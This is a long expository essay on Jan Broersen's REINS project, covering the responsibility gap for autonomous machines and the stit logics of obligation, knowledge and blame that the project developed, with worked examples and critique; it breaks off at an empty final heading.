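# Jan Broersen's REINS project on responsible intelligent systems

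## What the REINS project set out to do and what it delivered

The logician Jan Broersen led REINS (Responsible Intelligent Systems), a research project at Utrecht University, from 2014 to 2019. The European Research Council (ERC) funded it. Broersen wanted to define responsibility precisely enough for a computer to work out who is answerable for what when people and intelligent machines act together. He and his team used formal logic to look for that definition, mainly stit logic, a logic of agency built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that".

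The project arose from a worry that as people hand more and more decisions to machines, they may lose track of who is responsible for the results. The REINS team named medical and military robots, self-driving cars, automated traders on the financial markets, pacemakers and surveillance systems in its 2014 announcement. The team also collected actual cases on REINS's *Blog*. For example, after a bus accident in Boston in 2013, the navigation device makers TomTom and Garmin both became targets because it was unclear which of two devices the driver had used. Even if that were settled, it could still be unclear whether the designer, the manufacturer or the seller should answer for the device.

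### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made this worry more precise. He starts from the old condition that a person is responsible for an action only if she has control over it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision and can choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, this condition divides responsibility clearly. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does within those limits. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw. Some accidents are nobody's fault, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and in those cases society bears the cost.

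Learning machines upset this division. Matthias imagines an office tower's elevator system that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can fairly reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since delivery, and that nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented this failure. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for the growing class of such cases, in which the usual ways of assigning responsibility seem unjust because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions".

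The size of the gap depends on how engineers build the machine. A symbolic system stores its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, and Matthias grants that its makers can inspect and correct these at any time. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights, which nobody can interpret directly. If the network keeps learning while in use, it will make mistakes as it learns, and its makers have to allow them.

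Broersen cited Matthias when he presented his own project, but he began from a firmer premise. He and his team wrote in the REINS announcement that ultimately "only the human operators and designers can be responsible" for what an autonomous computational system chooses and does. This rules out holding the machine responsible, but it does not mean that some human always is, since Matthias would excuse a designer who could neither foresee nor prevent the harm. The premise alone therefore does not close the responsibility gap, and a sound method for checking responsibility should be able to find that nobody is responsible. Broersen took up the term again in 2015, in a three-page article for the Dutch journal *Filosofie* whose title translates roughly as "Responsible machines, responsibility gaps and the room for moral manoeuvre". Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. ir. Jan Broersen* lists it among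 his popular writings.

Philosophers still disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny it. They argue that either the harm is blameless, or the appropriate blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. This is close to Broersen's premise but includes more groups of people. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is instead an abundance of responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept itself is defective and proposes splitting it in two. A method for checking responsibility would be useful on any of these views. If Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right, it has to separate blameless harms from those that trace back to a designer, and if Kiener is right, it has to work out which of many people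 are responsible for what.

### Responsibility checking

Broersen's remedy was responsibility checking, which means computing from formal models who is responsible for what. In the proposal, reproduced on CORDIS (the EU's research database), he describes a program that takes as input a model of an intelligent system, a model of its environment, and a normative system such as a body of law. The program then answers decision problems (yes-or-no questions) about responsibilities, liabilities and risks.

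Broersen's team and the European Research Council's *Examples of ERC Consolidator Grant projects 2013* (2014) both used the self-driving car as the stock example. Suppose such a car hits a cyclist at dusk. The model of the car would cover what its sensors register and which manoeuvres its software can choose in each situation. The model of the environment would cover the road, the light, the cyclist and the person behind the wheel, who may or may not take over. The norms would come from traffic law, and perhaps also from the manufacturer's duties. An investigator could then use the program to check whether the person behind the wheel had an option that would have avoided the collision, whether she knew she had it, and whether the designers broke a norm by letting the software drive in that light. An engineer could also run the program before the car goes on sale, to find out what might go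 wrong and who would be liable.

Any such verdict depends on the models. If the engineers' model of the camera leaves out low sun, the program can compute correctly and still clear the wrong person. Someone also has to turn traffic law into formulas before the checking can start, which takes a lot of work.

Broersen split the task into three questions and gave each a sub-project. The first was how to represent responsibility, that is, which logical language can express what agents are responsible for when they act alone, in response to each other or jointly. The second was how to grade it, because people want to know who is responsible "and to what extent", as the team put it in REINS's *About*. For this he planned a probability-based language for weighing degrees of responsibility and risk against a given set of norms. The third was how to compute the answers.

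Broersen planned to use existing tools for the computing. Model checkers test whether a formula holds in a model of a system, and theorem provers search for a proof of a formula. Engineers use both to verify that software meets its specification. Broersen wanted to translate his new logics into older ones that these tools could already handle, and the team advertised in REINS's *PhD position* (2014) for a doctoral student to do this.

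*Responsible Intelligent Systems* (Broersen, 2014) gives the project's central goal as "designing the blueprints for a formal responsibility checking system". It is therefore fair to judge the project on whether it delivered blueprints, not a working program. Staff at the European Research Council went a little further in their description. They wrote first of theoretical groundwork for an automated prototype, and then of how Broersen's prototype might be used in medicine, the military, transport and finance.

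### The grant and the team

REINS won funding in the European Research Council's (ERC) first competition for Consolidator Grants, which support researchers seven to twelve years past the doctorate (call ERC-2013-CoG, project number 616512). The ERC funded 312 of more than 3,600 proposals, according to its press release *ERC Consolidator Grants* (2014), which highlights responsibility checking among a handful of topics. The entry *REINS* in an Italian compilation of EU project data lists a grant of €1,968,057 and a running time of 1 March 2014 to 28 February 2019. The ERC's own figure is €1.9 million, which matches if rounded down. The ERC's *ERC Consolidator Grants 2013 Results Physical Sciences and Engineering* lists REINS under PE6, the computer science panel.

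According to REINS's *Project members*, the team mixed computer scientists with philosophers and logicians. Broersen has a doctorate in computer science. Allard Tamminga, a philosophical logician, divided his time between Utrecht and Groningen. Hein Duijf, a mathematician, started a doctorate on logics for collective responsibility in May 2014 and defended it four years later. Estelle Doriot came from computer science in October 2014 to work on grades of responsibility relative to normative systems. Niels van Miltenburg brought expertise in the philosophy of action and free will. Aldo Ramírez Abarca, a logician from Amsterdam, joined in August 2016 to work on logics of responsibility, aiming to deploy them in active AI systems. Sander Beckers joined in January 2018 and worked on actual causation, the problem of determining which event actually caused a given outcome.

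Duijf's and Doriot's topics match the questions about representing and grading responsibility. Nobody on the page is listed as working on the translation to model checkers and theorem provers, though Ramírez Abarca's aim comes closest. The team also had no legal scholar, although Broersen had named legal theory as one of the project's three disciplines, alongside philosophy and computer science. Legal theorists did attend a workshop that REINS (2016) organised in Utrecht that April.

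The project began in Information and Computing Sciences but had moved to the Department of Philosophy and Religious Studies by the time the team advertised a postdoctoral post in REINS's *Vacancies*, with a deadline of 1 January 2017. Broersen is still in that department, now as professor of logical methods in artificial intelligence in the theoretical philosophy group. Utrecht University gives 11 May 2020 as the date of his inaugural lecture.

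### From a checking system to a study of concepts

After the move to philosophy, the REINS team at first still planned to build systems. In the same advertisement, it wrote that it now wanted to concentrate on "concrete architectures and systems" for responsible decision making and responsibility checking, and it asked for someone familiar with areas such as agent programming languages and rule-based reasoning. Two years later, in his invitation to the closing symposium, *Call for Participation Symposium on Responsible Intelligent Systems, Utrecht 11-13 February 2019*, Broersen (2018) wrote that the original goal had "evolved into a more general objective", namely to understand the concepts involved in responsibility and to find the formal models that characterise them.

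The talks at the symposium support this. The notice by REINS (2018) mistakenly dates the symposium to February 2018; the recordings in REINS's *Library* are dated February 2019. Ramírez Abarca spoke on what agents ought to do given what they know, Tamminga and Duijf on collective obligations, van Miltenburg and a colleague on the unity of group action, and Beckers on the causal conditions for moral responsibility. Broersen looked back on five years of research. To judge by the titles, no team member presented a checking system. The speaker whose topic was closest to a working application came from the Dutch national police.

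In CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the team claims only "initial answers". It argues that checking responsibility requires examining how an intelligent system's mechanisms form its intentions, and what part those mechanisms play in tracing a wrong outcome back to the people who designed them. Broersen had been moving towards this view for some time. Utrecht University lists several of his talks, including "Intention as the locus of moral responsibility" in March 2016 and, that December, a formal treatment of responsibility after the fact. The second was subtitled "who downed MH17?", referring to the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

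Applied to the car, the idea would work roughly as follows. The software holds explicit goals and explicit rules for choosing among them. It forms the intention to overtake the cyclist because one rule ranks punctuality above a safe distance. An investigator finds the rule, shows that the collision would not have happened without it, and arrives at whoever wrote it or approved it. For the formal side of such reasoning the team offered several logics built on stit. It left the programming to future work. Liability and risk, which stood beside responsibility in the proposal, do not come up in the summary's account of checking, and neither do the translations to existing tools. (The team's other answer, on giving machines moral rules of their own, belongs to machine ethics.)

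The team acknowledged that its approach presupposes symbolic programming. This is a serious limitation, because one can trace an outcome to a rule, and the rule to its author, only if there is a rule. Matthias found the responsibility gap widest in machines whose makers cannot read what the machine has learned, and Kiener notes that the best-performing AI systems, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to control and understand. The method is therefore least applicable to the systems that cause the most concern. Even a symbolically programmed car raises Matthias's question once it learns, because it may follow rules that its designers can read but did not write.

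Broersen justified his choice in 2018 by writing that responsibility is "too abstract and precarious a notion to be learned through data-driven ...". He may well be right, but whether a machine can learn what responsibility is from data is a separate question from whether people can establish who is responsible for a machine trained on data. The 2014 plan left more room for such machines than the final report did, because it required only a model of the intelligent system and did not require the system itself to run on symbols. An approximate model of how a neural network behaves might have served, though its verdicts would have been less certain.

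Work on the logics has continued since the grant ended. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, a 2023 paper on checking multi-agent systems, cites a stit logic of responsibility that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen published in 2022. In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, also from 2023, Ramírez Abarca still said only that implementing such logics "might prove relevant" to the design and verification of ethical AI. In 2024, other researchers published *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, which contains a proof-search algorithm for a widely studied stit logic of obligation. The algorithm determines whether a formula is valid and produces a certificate for its answer. That covers some of what Broersen had wanted from theorem provers, but somebody would still have to describe a car, a road and a traffic code in formulas.

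## How the project's logics connect action, knowledge and obligation

Describing a car, its driver and their duties in formulas requires a language for action. Broersen's team used stit logic, which the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in the 1980s. The formula [α]φ means "agent α sees to it that φ", where φ is any statement, such as "the car stops". In 2001 the philosopher John Horty developed stit logic into a deontic logic, a logic of obligation, by ranking an agent's possible actions by how good their outcomes are. The REINS logics of obligation extend Horty's.

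Ramírez Abarca and Broersen point out in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) that a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but does not know how has an excuse. A logic of responsibility therefore has to represent what agents know when they act. This was the hard part, because simply adding knowledge to Horty's logic gives some odd results.

### Choices in branching time

Stit logic represents time as a tree. Each moment m has a single past, but several futures may branch from it. A history h is one complete path through the tree, and Hₘ is the set of histories that pass through m. A statement may be true at m on one history and false on another, so logicians evaluate formulas at a pair ⟨m, h⟩, called a situation.

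An agent who acts rules out some histories but rarely narrows them down to one, because other agents are acting too. Her options at m form a partition of Hₘ, so every history through m belongs to exactly one option. Two restrictions apply. An agent cannot yet choose between histories that divide only at a later moment. Agents are also independent, which means that nobody can block another agent's option by a simultaneous choice. If we pick one option for each agent, in any combination, at least one history belongs to all the options picked.

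Finally, each history has a value, a real number that is the same for all agents, unlike the personal payoffs in game theory. Horty leaves open what this number measures; it could be the agents' total or average welfare.

The main operators have the following truth conditions, where ⊨ means "makes true":

- ⟨m, h⟩ ⊨ □φ if and only if ⟨m, h′⟩ ⊨ φ for every h′ in Hₘ. In words, φ is settled at m. The formula ◇φ, short for ¬□¬φ, means that φ is still possible.
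- ⟨m, h⟩ ⊨ [α]φ if and only if ⟨m, h′⟩ ⊨ φ for every h′ in the option of α that contains h. In words, what α is doing guarantees φ, whatever the others do.
- ⟨m, h⟩ ⊨ K_αφ if and only if ⟨m′, h′⟩ ⊨ φ for every situation with ⟨m, h⟩ ~α ⟨m′, h′⟩. The relation ~α links situations that α cannot tell apart, so α knows φ when φ holds in all of them.
- ⟨m, h⟩ ⊨ ⊙[α]φ if and only if ⟨m, h′⟩ ⊨ φ for every h′ in every optimal option of α at m. In words, α ought to see to it that φ when all her best options guarantee φ.

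An option is optimal if no other option dominates it. To test for dominance, Horty compares options separately for each combination of choices by the other agents. Independence ensures that each of the agent's options is compatible with every such combination. On a simpler test, L′ dominates L if every history in L′ is at least as good as every history in L, but not the other way round. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *Logics of Responsibility*, his doctoral thesis under Broersen, uses a small game to show why this is too crude when other agents are involved. Two gamblers each lay down a coin. If yours is heads up, the house pays you 10 or 5, depending on the other coin; if yours is tails up, it pays you 9 or 4. Heads earns you one more whatever the other gambler does, but it doesn't dominate tails on the simpler test, because the 9 you could get with tails is more than the 5 you could get with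 heads.

### Horty's three bets on a hidden coin

Horty's puzzles show what goes wrong when α knows too little. Somebody places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from α. She can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. The puzzles differ only in what she gets for refraining, and each is named below after that amount.

| What α does | Payoff if the coin is heads up | Payoff if the coin is tails up |
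|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | €10 | €0 |
| Bets on tails | €0 | €10 |
| Refrains, in the €5 bet | €5 | €5 |
| Refrains, in the €10 bet | €10 | €10 |
| Refrains, in the €0 bet | €0 | €0 |

In the €5 bet, the only optimal option is to bet on whichever side of the coin is facing up, so α ought to gamble (G). Since this holds in every situation she considers possible, K_α⊙[α]G is true, meaning that she knows she ought to gamble. But if she gambles, she could easily end up with nothing, whereas refraining would guarantee her €5.

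In the €10 bet, α should refrain, since gambling cannot pay more and may pay less. But if the coin is heads up, betting on heads and refraining both pay €10, so both are optimal. Since one of these optimal actions is a gamble, ⊙[α]¬G is false. The same reasoning applies if the coin is tails up. So α does not know that she ought to refrain, because on this definition it is not true that she ought to.

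In the €0 bet the optimal option is again the correct bet, and it guarantees a win (W). So α knows that she ought to win, but this is no help in deciding what to do. Neither bet wins in both positions of the coin, and ◇K_α[α]W is false: she cannot knowingly win. This violates the principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", at least if "can" means being able to do something knowingly. (The principle is itself ambiguous, and *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes ten readings of it.)

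Ramírez Abarca gives an example in which lives depend on this. Ten miners are trapped by rising water in either shaft A or shaft B, and the leader of the rescue team does not know which. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other drowns them all, and if she blocks neither, one miner will probably die. Her choice has the same structure as the €5 bet, except that refraining has a payoff of 9. On Horty's definition, she knows that she ought to block one of the shafts.

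### The subjective ought

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) concluded in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* that two different oughts were being confused. They kept Horty's ought as the objective one, which depends on the facts whether or not the agent knows them. They added a subjective ought, written here as ⊙ˢ[α]φ, which depends on how the agent's actions compare across all the situations she cannot tell apart.

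They first changed what α does not know. In Horty's version of the puzzles, she cannot tell any of the six situations apart, even those in which she makes different bets. In theirs, she knows which bet she is making but not whether the coin is heads up or tails up. The relation ~α therefore links the two situations in which she bets on heads to each other, and likewise the two in which she bets on tails and the two in which she refrains.

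The counterpart of an option L at another moment m′ is its epistemic cluster, the set of all h′ in Hₘ′ such that ⟨m, h⟩ ~α ⟨m′, h′⟩ for some h in L. Option L′ is subjectively at least as good as L if, at every moment α cannot distinguish from her own, the cluster of L′ does at least as well as the cluster of L (again for each combination of choices by other agents). An option is subjectively optimal if no other option is subjectively better. ⊙ˢ[α]φ is true if all the subjectively optimal options guarantee φ at every moment α cannot distinguish from her own.

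For the bets, this means comparing pairs of payoffs, with the payoff for heads listed first. Betting on heads gives (10, 0) and betting on tails gives (0, 10).

In the €5 bet refraining gives (5, 5). No pair is at least as good as another in both places, so all three actions are subjectively optimal. Two of them are gambles and one is not, so α is subjectively obliged neither to gamble nor to refrain. In the €10 bet refraining gives (10, 10), which beats both gambles. Therefore α subjectively ought to refrain, and she knows that she ought to.

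In the €0 bet, refraining gives (0, 0). Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list all three actions as subjectively optimal here, which seems to be a mistake. By their own definition, (10, 0) beats (0, 0) because it is better if the coin is heads up and no worse if it is tails up. So only the two bets are optimal, and α subjectively ought to gamble, which is sensible when she has nothing to lose. Their main conclusion still holds. Neither bet guarantees a win, so it is not the case that α subjectively ought to win.

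Two general laws follow from the definition and two assumptions about knowledge. The first, ⊙ˢ[α]φ → ◇K_αφ, ensures that agents can knowingly do whatever they subjectively ought to do. The second, ⊙ˢ[α]φ → K_α□⊙ˢ[α]φ, ensures that they always know their subjective obligations, so they cannot plead ignorance of them. Objective and subjective obligations do not imply each other, and ignorance of the facts can excuse an agent from an objective obligation.

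One assumption is that an agent has the same actions available in situations she cannot tell apart. The other, K_αφ → [α]φ, is that an agent knows only what her own action guarantees. This restricts the logic considerably, because it excludes cases in which someone knows what another agent is choosing at the same moment. The logic can represent a driver who sees a cyclist begin to swerve only if the modeller places the cyclist's choice before the driver's.

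### Horty's action types

Horty had his own solution, which uses types of action. In basic stit logic an option belongs to one agent at one moment, so betting on heads with the coin heads up and betting on heads with the coin tails up are two different options. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, add labels that mark such options as instances of one action type. In another 2019 article, Horty ranks these types. One type is at least as good as another if it does at least as well at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from her own, and the agent ought to do whatever the best types guarantee at all those moments. This gives the same results for the coin bets as the subjective ought.

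Ramírez Abarca and Broersen make three complaints about this approach. It departs from Horty's 2001 theory, which ranked options directly. It also restricts what agents can know. If α cannot tell one situation at m from one at m′, then she cannot tell any of the situations at m from any at m′. This makes K_αφ → □φ a law, so agents know only what is already settled and never know which action they are performing. Lastly, Horty has to require that indistinguishable moments offer the same types, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen saw no way to express this in the logic without infinitely many axioms.

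The complaint about knowledge is weaker because Horty has a second operator, for what an agent knowingly does, which unlike the first covers her own action. The complaint about axioms matters more for a project that hoped to use theorem provers. When Ramírez Abarca wrote his thesis, it was still an open problem whether Horty's logic can have a complete set of axioms.

The thesis also contains a stronger argument against types. It proves that any model with action types can be converted into one without them in which the subjective oughts match Horty's, so types are dispensable. But someone still has to specify which actions count as the same. Horty does this with labels, whereas Broersen and Ramírez Abarca use the relation ~α to pair each bet with its counterpart. An engineer modelling a real system might well find labels easier to write down.

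### Oughts based on belief

The subjective ought does not help the leader of the rescue team. Blocking shaft A saves all ten miners if they are in A and none if they are in B. Blocking B does the reverse, and blocking neither saves about nine in either case. As in the €5 bet, no action beats another, so she has no subjective obligation to leave both shafts open, although most people would think she should. The subjective ought does not take into account how likely she thinks each possibility is.

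Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add this with a doxastic ought, ⊙ᴮ[α]φ (from the Greek for "belief"). Each agent has a probability function μ over situations. The expected value of an option L is

EU(L) = Σ μ(h′ | what α knows at ⟨m′, h′⟩) · Value(h′),

where the sum runs over all the histories h′ in the clusters of L. The formula ⊙ᴮ[α]φ is true if φ holds throughout the clusters of every option with the highest expected value.

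In the €5 bet, suppose α gives heads probability p, whichever bet she makes. Betting on heads is worth 10p, betting on tails 10(1 − p), and refraining 5. At p = 0.6 these values are 6, 4 and 5, so she doxastically ought to bet on heads. Below one half, she ought to bet on tails. At exactly one half all three options are worth 5, and she has no doxastic obligation to gamble or to refrain, just as with the subjective ought. But at p = 0.51 she ought to give up a certain €5 and accept a 49% chance of getting nothing. Horty meant his first puzzle to show that a duty to take such a risk is absurd, yet maximising expected value imposes that duty on anyone who thinks one side of the coin is even slightly more likely. It gives a more plausible result for the miners, where the leader ought to leave both shafts open unless she is more than 90% sure where the men are.

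The main example in the 2021 paper comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless he has gone at least eight hours without food. He ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen assign a value of 1 to anaesthetising a patient with an empty stomach, −1 to anaesthetising one who has eaten, and 0 to withholding the anaesthetic. The patient has eaten, so the anaesthetist objectively ought to withhold it. Subjectively she has no obligation either way, because giving the anaesthetic is better than withholding it if the stomach is empty and worse if it is full. She considers an empty stomach nine times as likely as a full one, so giving the anaesthetic has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, against 0 for withholding it. She therefore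 doxastically ought to give it, and she knows this. They consider this, together with what she would have believed on learning that the patient had not eaten, a good reason to excuse her.

The excuse depends heavily on the value assigned to the patient's death. If it is −10, which does not seem excessive, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic drops to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the anaesthetist ought to have withheld it. The model also leaves out where her probabilities come from. An anaesthetist who assumed that the patient had not eaten, without looking at the chart, would hardly deserve the same excuse, but she could have the same probabilities and therefore the same doxastic ought.

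The doxastic ought can contradict the subjective one. In the 2021 paper's variant of the example, giving the anaesthetic is better if the stomach is empty and no worse if it is full, but the anaesthetist doxastically ought to withhold it. This can happen only if the probability she assigns to an empty stomach depends on what she does. Suppose that if the stomach is empty, giving the anaesthetic has a value of 2 and withholding it a value of 1, and that both have a value of 0 if it is full. If she thinks an empty stomach is 10% likely given that she gives the anaesthetic and 90% likely given that she withholds it, the expected values are 0.2 for giving it and 0.9 for withholding it. The same conflict arises in Newcomb's problem, where a person's choice is evidence about something it cannot influence. An auditor who used both oughts would have to decide which takes precedence.

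### Proof systems and automated reasoning

A computer needs rules of proof to reason with these obligations. A proof system is sound if it proves only formulas that are true in all models of a given class, complete if it proves every such formula, and decidable if some procedure can always determine in finite time whether a formula is provable.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen proved soundness and completeness for their logic of objective and subjective oughts, but completeness holds for models with two value functions, one for each kind of ought, whereas the coin bets use only one. In some models of this wider class, the objective ought ranks outcomes by, say, the patient's survival and the subjective ought ranks them by something else. They conceded that they had no philosophical grounds for allowing this. Because the completeness result is for the wider class, the system may also be unable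 to prove some laws connecting the two oughts that hold whenever both use the same values. In his thesis, Ramírez Abarca gives separate proof systems for the objective and the subjective ought, each complete for the models used in the examples. Finding such a system for the combined logic was still an open problem.

The logic with beliefs is sound, complete and decidable, again for a wider class of models, which here have three value functions. Decidability means that a procedure exists for checking whether any given formula is valid, but that procedure may be too slow to be useful.

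Later work on automated proof has focused on simpler logics. Lyon and van Berkel's *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) gave a proof search for stit logic without obligations, but the search was guaranteed to terminate only with a single agent. The 2024 paper *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* extends this work to any finite number of agents and to Horty's objective ought. Its algorithm checks for loops so the search always ends. If it finds no proof, it constructs a counter-model, a situation in which the formula is false, so a user can see why the formula fails.

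The paper applies the algorithm to three tasks: deriving an agent's duties from a list of facts and norms, checking whether a planned choice complies with them, and checking whether the agent can still fulfil all her duties together. In one example, two cyclists, Jade and Kai, ride towards each other. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right, but British traffic law obliges each to keep left. The models mark which outcomes are ideal for each agent, so they need no numerical values. This suits checking responsibility against a traffic code, which forbids and requires things without putting a value on them.

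However, the 2024 logic has no operators for knowledge or belief, so it covers neither the subjective nor the doxastic ought. It could be used to establish that the anaesthetist ought to have withheld the anaesthetic, but it cannot express her excuse. Reasoning with it may also be slow. The paper cites an earlier result that deciding stit logic with several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without obligations, so the time needed can grow at least exponentially with the length of the formula. For model checking, which is closer to what Broersen had planned, the paper cites an algorithm that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published in 2021 for a variant of Horty's logic.

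## How the project's logics define responsibility and blame

In most legal systems, a harmful act is a crime only if the person who did it had a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. Broersen built his logic of blame on this principle. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009; journal publication 2011) takes five degrees of guilt from American law. A person acts purposefully if the harm is her goal, knowingly if she is certain it will follow, recklessly if she knows she is risking it, and negligently if she overlooks a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Under strict liability, her state of mind makes no difference.

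Broersen turned these degrees into different kinds of duty. Let V mean that a violation has occurred, and suppose that a driver α has to stop at a crossing (s). Three of his formulas are then:

- Strict liability, □(¬[α]s → [α]V): α commits a violation if her action does not guarantee that the car stops.
- Recklessness, □(¬K_α[α]s → [α]V): α commits a violation if she does not knowingly stop the car.
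- Acting knowingly, □(K_α[α]¬s → [α]V): α commits a violation if she knowingly keeps the car going.

Broersen treats negligence the same way as strict liability, because ignorance is no excuse under either. He left out purposeful acts because his logic had no operator for goals.

Broersen considered strict liability the strongest kind of duty because it allows no excuses, but his formulas make it weaker than the duty not to be reckless. Suppose a driver does not know which pedal is the brake, presses one and happens to stop. She has met the strict duty to stop, but she has violated the duty not to be reckless because she did not knowingly stop the car. That is a sensible way to treat recklessness, but it requires more of her than strict liability does.

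### Three categories and six formulas

Broersen derived three categories of responsibility from this analysis, as Ramírez Abarca explains in his thesis. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if she brought it about, informationally responsible if she did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if she did so knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen gave a first set of formulas in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (2022), which Ramírez Abarca revised a year later in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*. In the revised set, shown here, I_αφ means that α intends φ at the moment of acting.

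| Category | Active form | Passive form |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ |
| Informational | K_α[α]φ ∧ ◇K_α[α]¬φ | φ ∧ K_α¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K_α[α]¬φ |
| Motivational | K_α[α]φ ∧ I_α[α]φ ∧ ◇K_α[α]¬φ | φ ∧ K_α¬[α]¬φ ∧ I_α¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇K_α[α]¬φ |

In the passive column, K_α¬[α]¬φ means that α knows she is not preventing φ. Motivational responsibility implies informational responsibility, which implies causal responsibility. Each active form also implies the passive form beside it.

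The 2023 paper opens with a Texas judge trying a woman for first-degree murder. She drove into a traffic officer who was holding up a stop sign while schoolchildren crossed the road. The officer died and some of the children were badly hurt. The paper does not work out the case, but the thesis goes through several versions of it. Here φ means "the car keeps going".

In the simplest version, the driver sees the children, could brake and chooses not to, so she is motivationally responsible. In the second version, a terrorist in the car threatens to shoot her family if she stops. She still knows what she is doing, but Ramírez Abarca holds that she does not intend it, so she is informationally but not motivationally responsible. In the third, a hacker has secretly swapped the functions of the pedals, so the car speeds up when she tries to brake. She does not know that she is keeping the car going,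 so she is only causally responsible, and only because she could have stopped by pressing the accelerator. If the hacker had disabled both pedals, she could not have stopped the car and would not be responsible in any of the three senses.

The parts of the formulas that begin with ◇ were not in the 2022 version. They express the principle that a person is responsible only if she could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in order to attack it. Ramírez Abarca chose a demanding form of the principle. α must have had an option that guaranteed the absence of φ, so it is not enough that φ was avoidable. For the two higher categories, she must also have been able to take that option knowingly. He chose this form mainly because it keeps the relation between the active and passive forms simple. He admits that it amounts to "leniency on blameworthy agents".

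The policy is very lenient. In the €0 bet on the hidden coin, a gambler who refrains from betting knows that she will not win. Yet she is not informationally responsible for this, because she could not have knowingly won, although either bet would have given her a chance. Similarly, suppose a doctor has two antidotes, knows that only one of them works but not which, and gives the patient neither. If the patient dies, the doctor is only causally responsible. The driver with the swapped pedals is also only causally responsible, but she was trying to stop, whereas the doctor knew that he was giving up the patient's only chance. Ramírez Abarca grants that some people will find his policy too lenient, and he encourages readers to try other conditions.

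### Levels of blame

Responsibility leads to blame or praise only in the light of a duty. Suppose that α has failed to do something. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes four levels of blame, from the highest to the lowest:

1. She ought to have done it both objectively and subjectively.
2. She ought to have done it subjectively but not objectively.
3. She ought to have done it objectively but not subjectively.
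4. She had neither obligation, so there is nothing to blame her for (unless she ought to have done the opposite).

Each level has three degrees. Blame is low if α is only causally responsible for the failure and high if she is responsible in all three senses. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) describe the middle degree as one in which she acts knowingly but not intentionally.

The driver who simply chooses not to stop is at level 1, in the high degree. The driver whose family is under threat is also at level 1, but in the middle degree. The driver with the swapped pedals objectively ought to stop, but since she cannot knowingly do so, she has no subjective obligation to. That puts her at level 3, in the low degree.

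This ranking gives a worse result for the leader of the mine rescue. She objectively ought to block one of the shafts, and she knowingly and intentionally leaves both open. Since she could knowingly have blocked one, she is at level 3 in the high degree, even though most people would approve of her decision. The 2022 paper also included the doxastic ought, which counts in her favour, but it did not settle how much each combination of oughts raises or lowers the blame.

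The levels also don't depend on how much harm was done. A driver who deliberately runs a red light on an empty road can be at the same level and degree as a murderer, though a court would want to distinguish between them.

### Intention and side effects

The middle and high degrees differ in what the agent α intends. Ramírez Abarca represents an intention as a set of situations compatible with what α knows before she acts. The agent intends φ, written I_αφ, if φ holds throughout at least one such set. Any two of these sets overlap, so α never intends both φ and ¬φ.

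Two of the axioms cause trouble. One is □K_αφ → I_αφ, by which agents intend whatever they know will happen regardless of what anyone does. The other is I_α(φ → ψ) → (I_αφ → I_αψ). Suppose α knows before acting that φ cannot happen without ψ:

1. □K_α(φ → ψ), by assumption.
2. I_α(φ → ψ), from line 1 and the first axiom.
3. I_αφ → I_αψ, from line 2 and the second axiom.

So if α intends φ, she also intends every side effect that she knows must come with it. Philosophers call this the side-effect problem, and their usual example is a man who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled. He expects and accepts the pain, but he would surely deny that he intends it.

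In his thesis, Ramírez Abarca replies that the agents in his logic are perfect reasoners who know all the consequences of what they know, whereas the man at the dentist only believes that the filling will hurt. He asks whether the man could really intend the filling without intending the pain if he were absolutely certain it would hurt. For sceptics, he also offers a narrower notion called deliberative intention, defined as I_αφ ∧ ¬□K_αφ, which excludes whatever α knows would have happened anyway. But the man still deliberatively intends the pain, because he could have avoided it by staying at home, and Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that such side effects remain intended.

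The appeal to certainty is hard to reconcile with the law that inspired the three categories. American law uses certainty about the result to define acting knowingly, as distinct from acting purposefully. If certainty turned side effects into goals, acting knowingly would often count as acting purposefully too.

It also undermines the thesis's verdict on the driver whose family is threatened. She presumably intends her family to survive. If she is certain that they will survive only if she drives on, she intends to drive on, and her blame rises from the middle degree to the high one. Ramírez Abarca can keep his verdict only by assuming that she does not intend to save her family or that she doubts the threat.

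### Causes and counterfactuals

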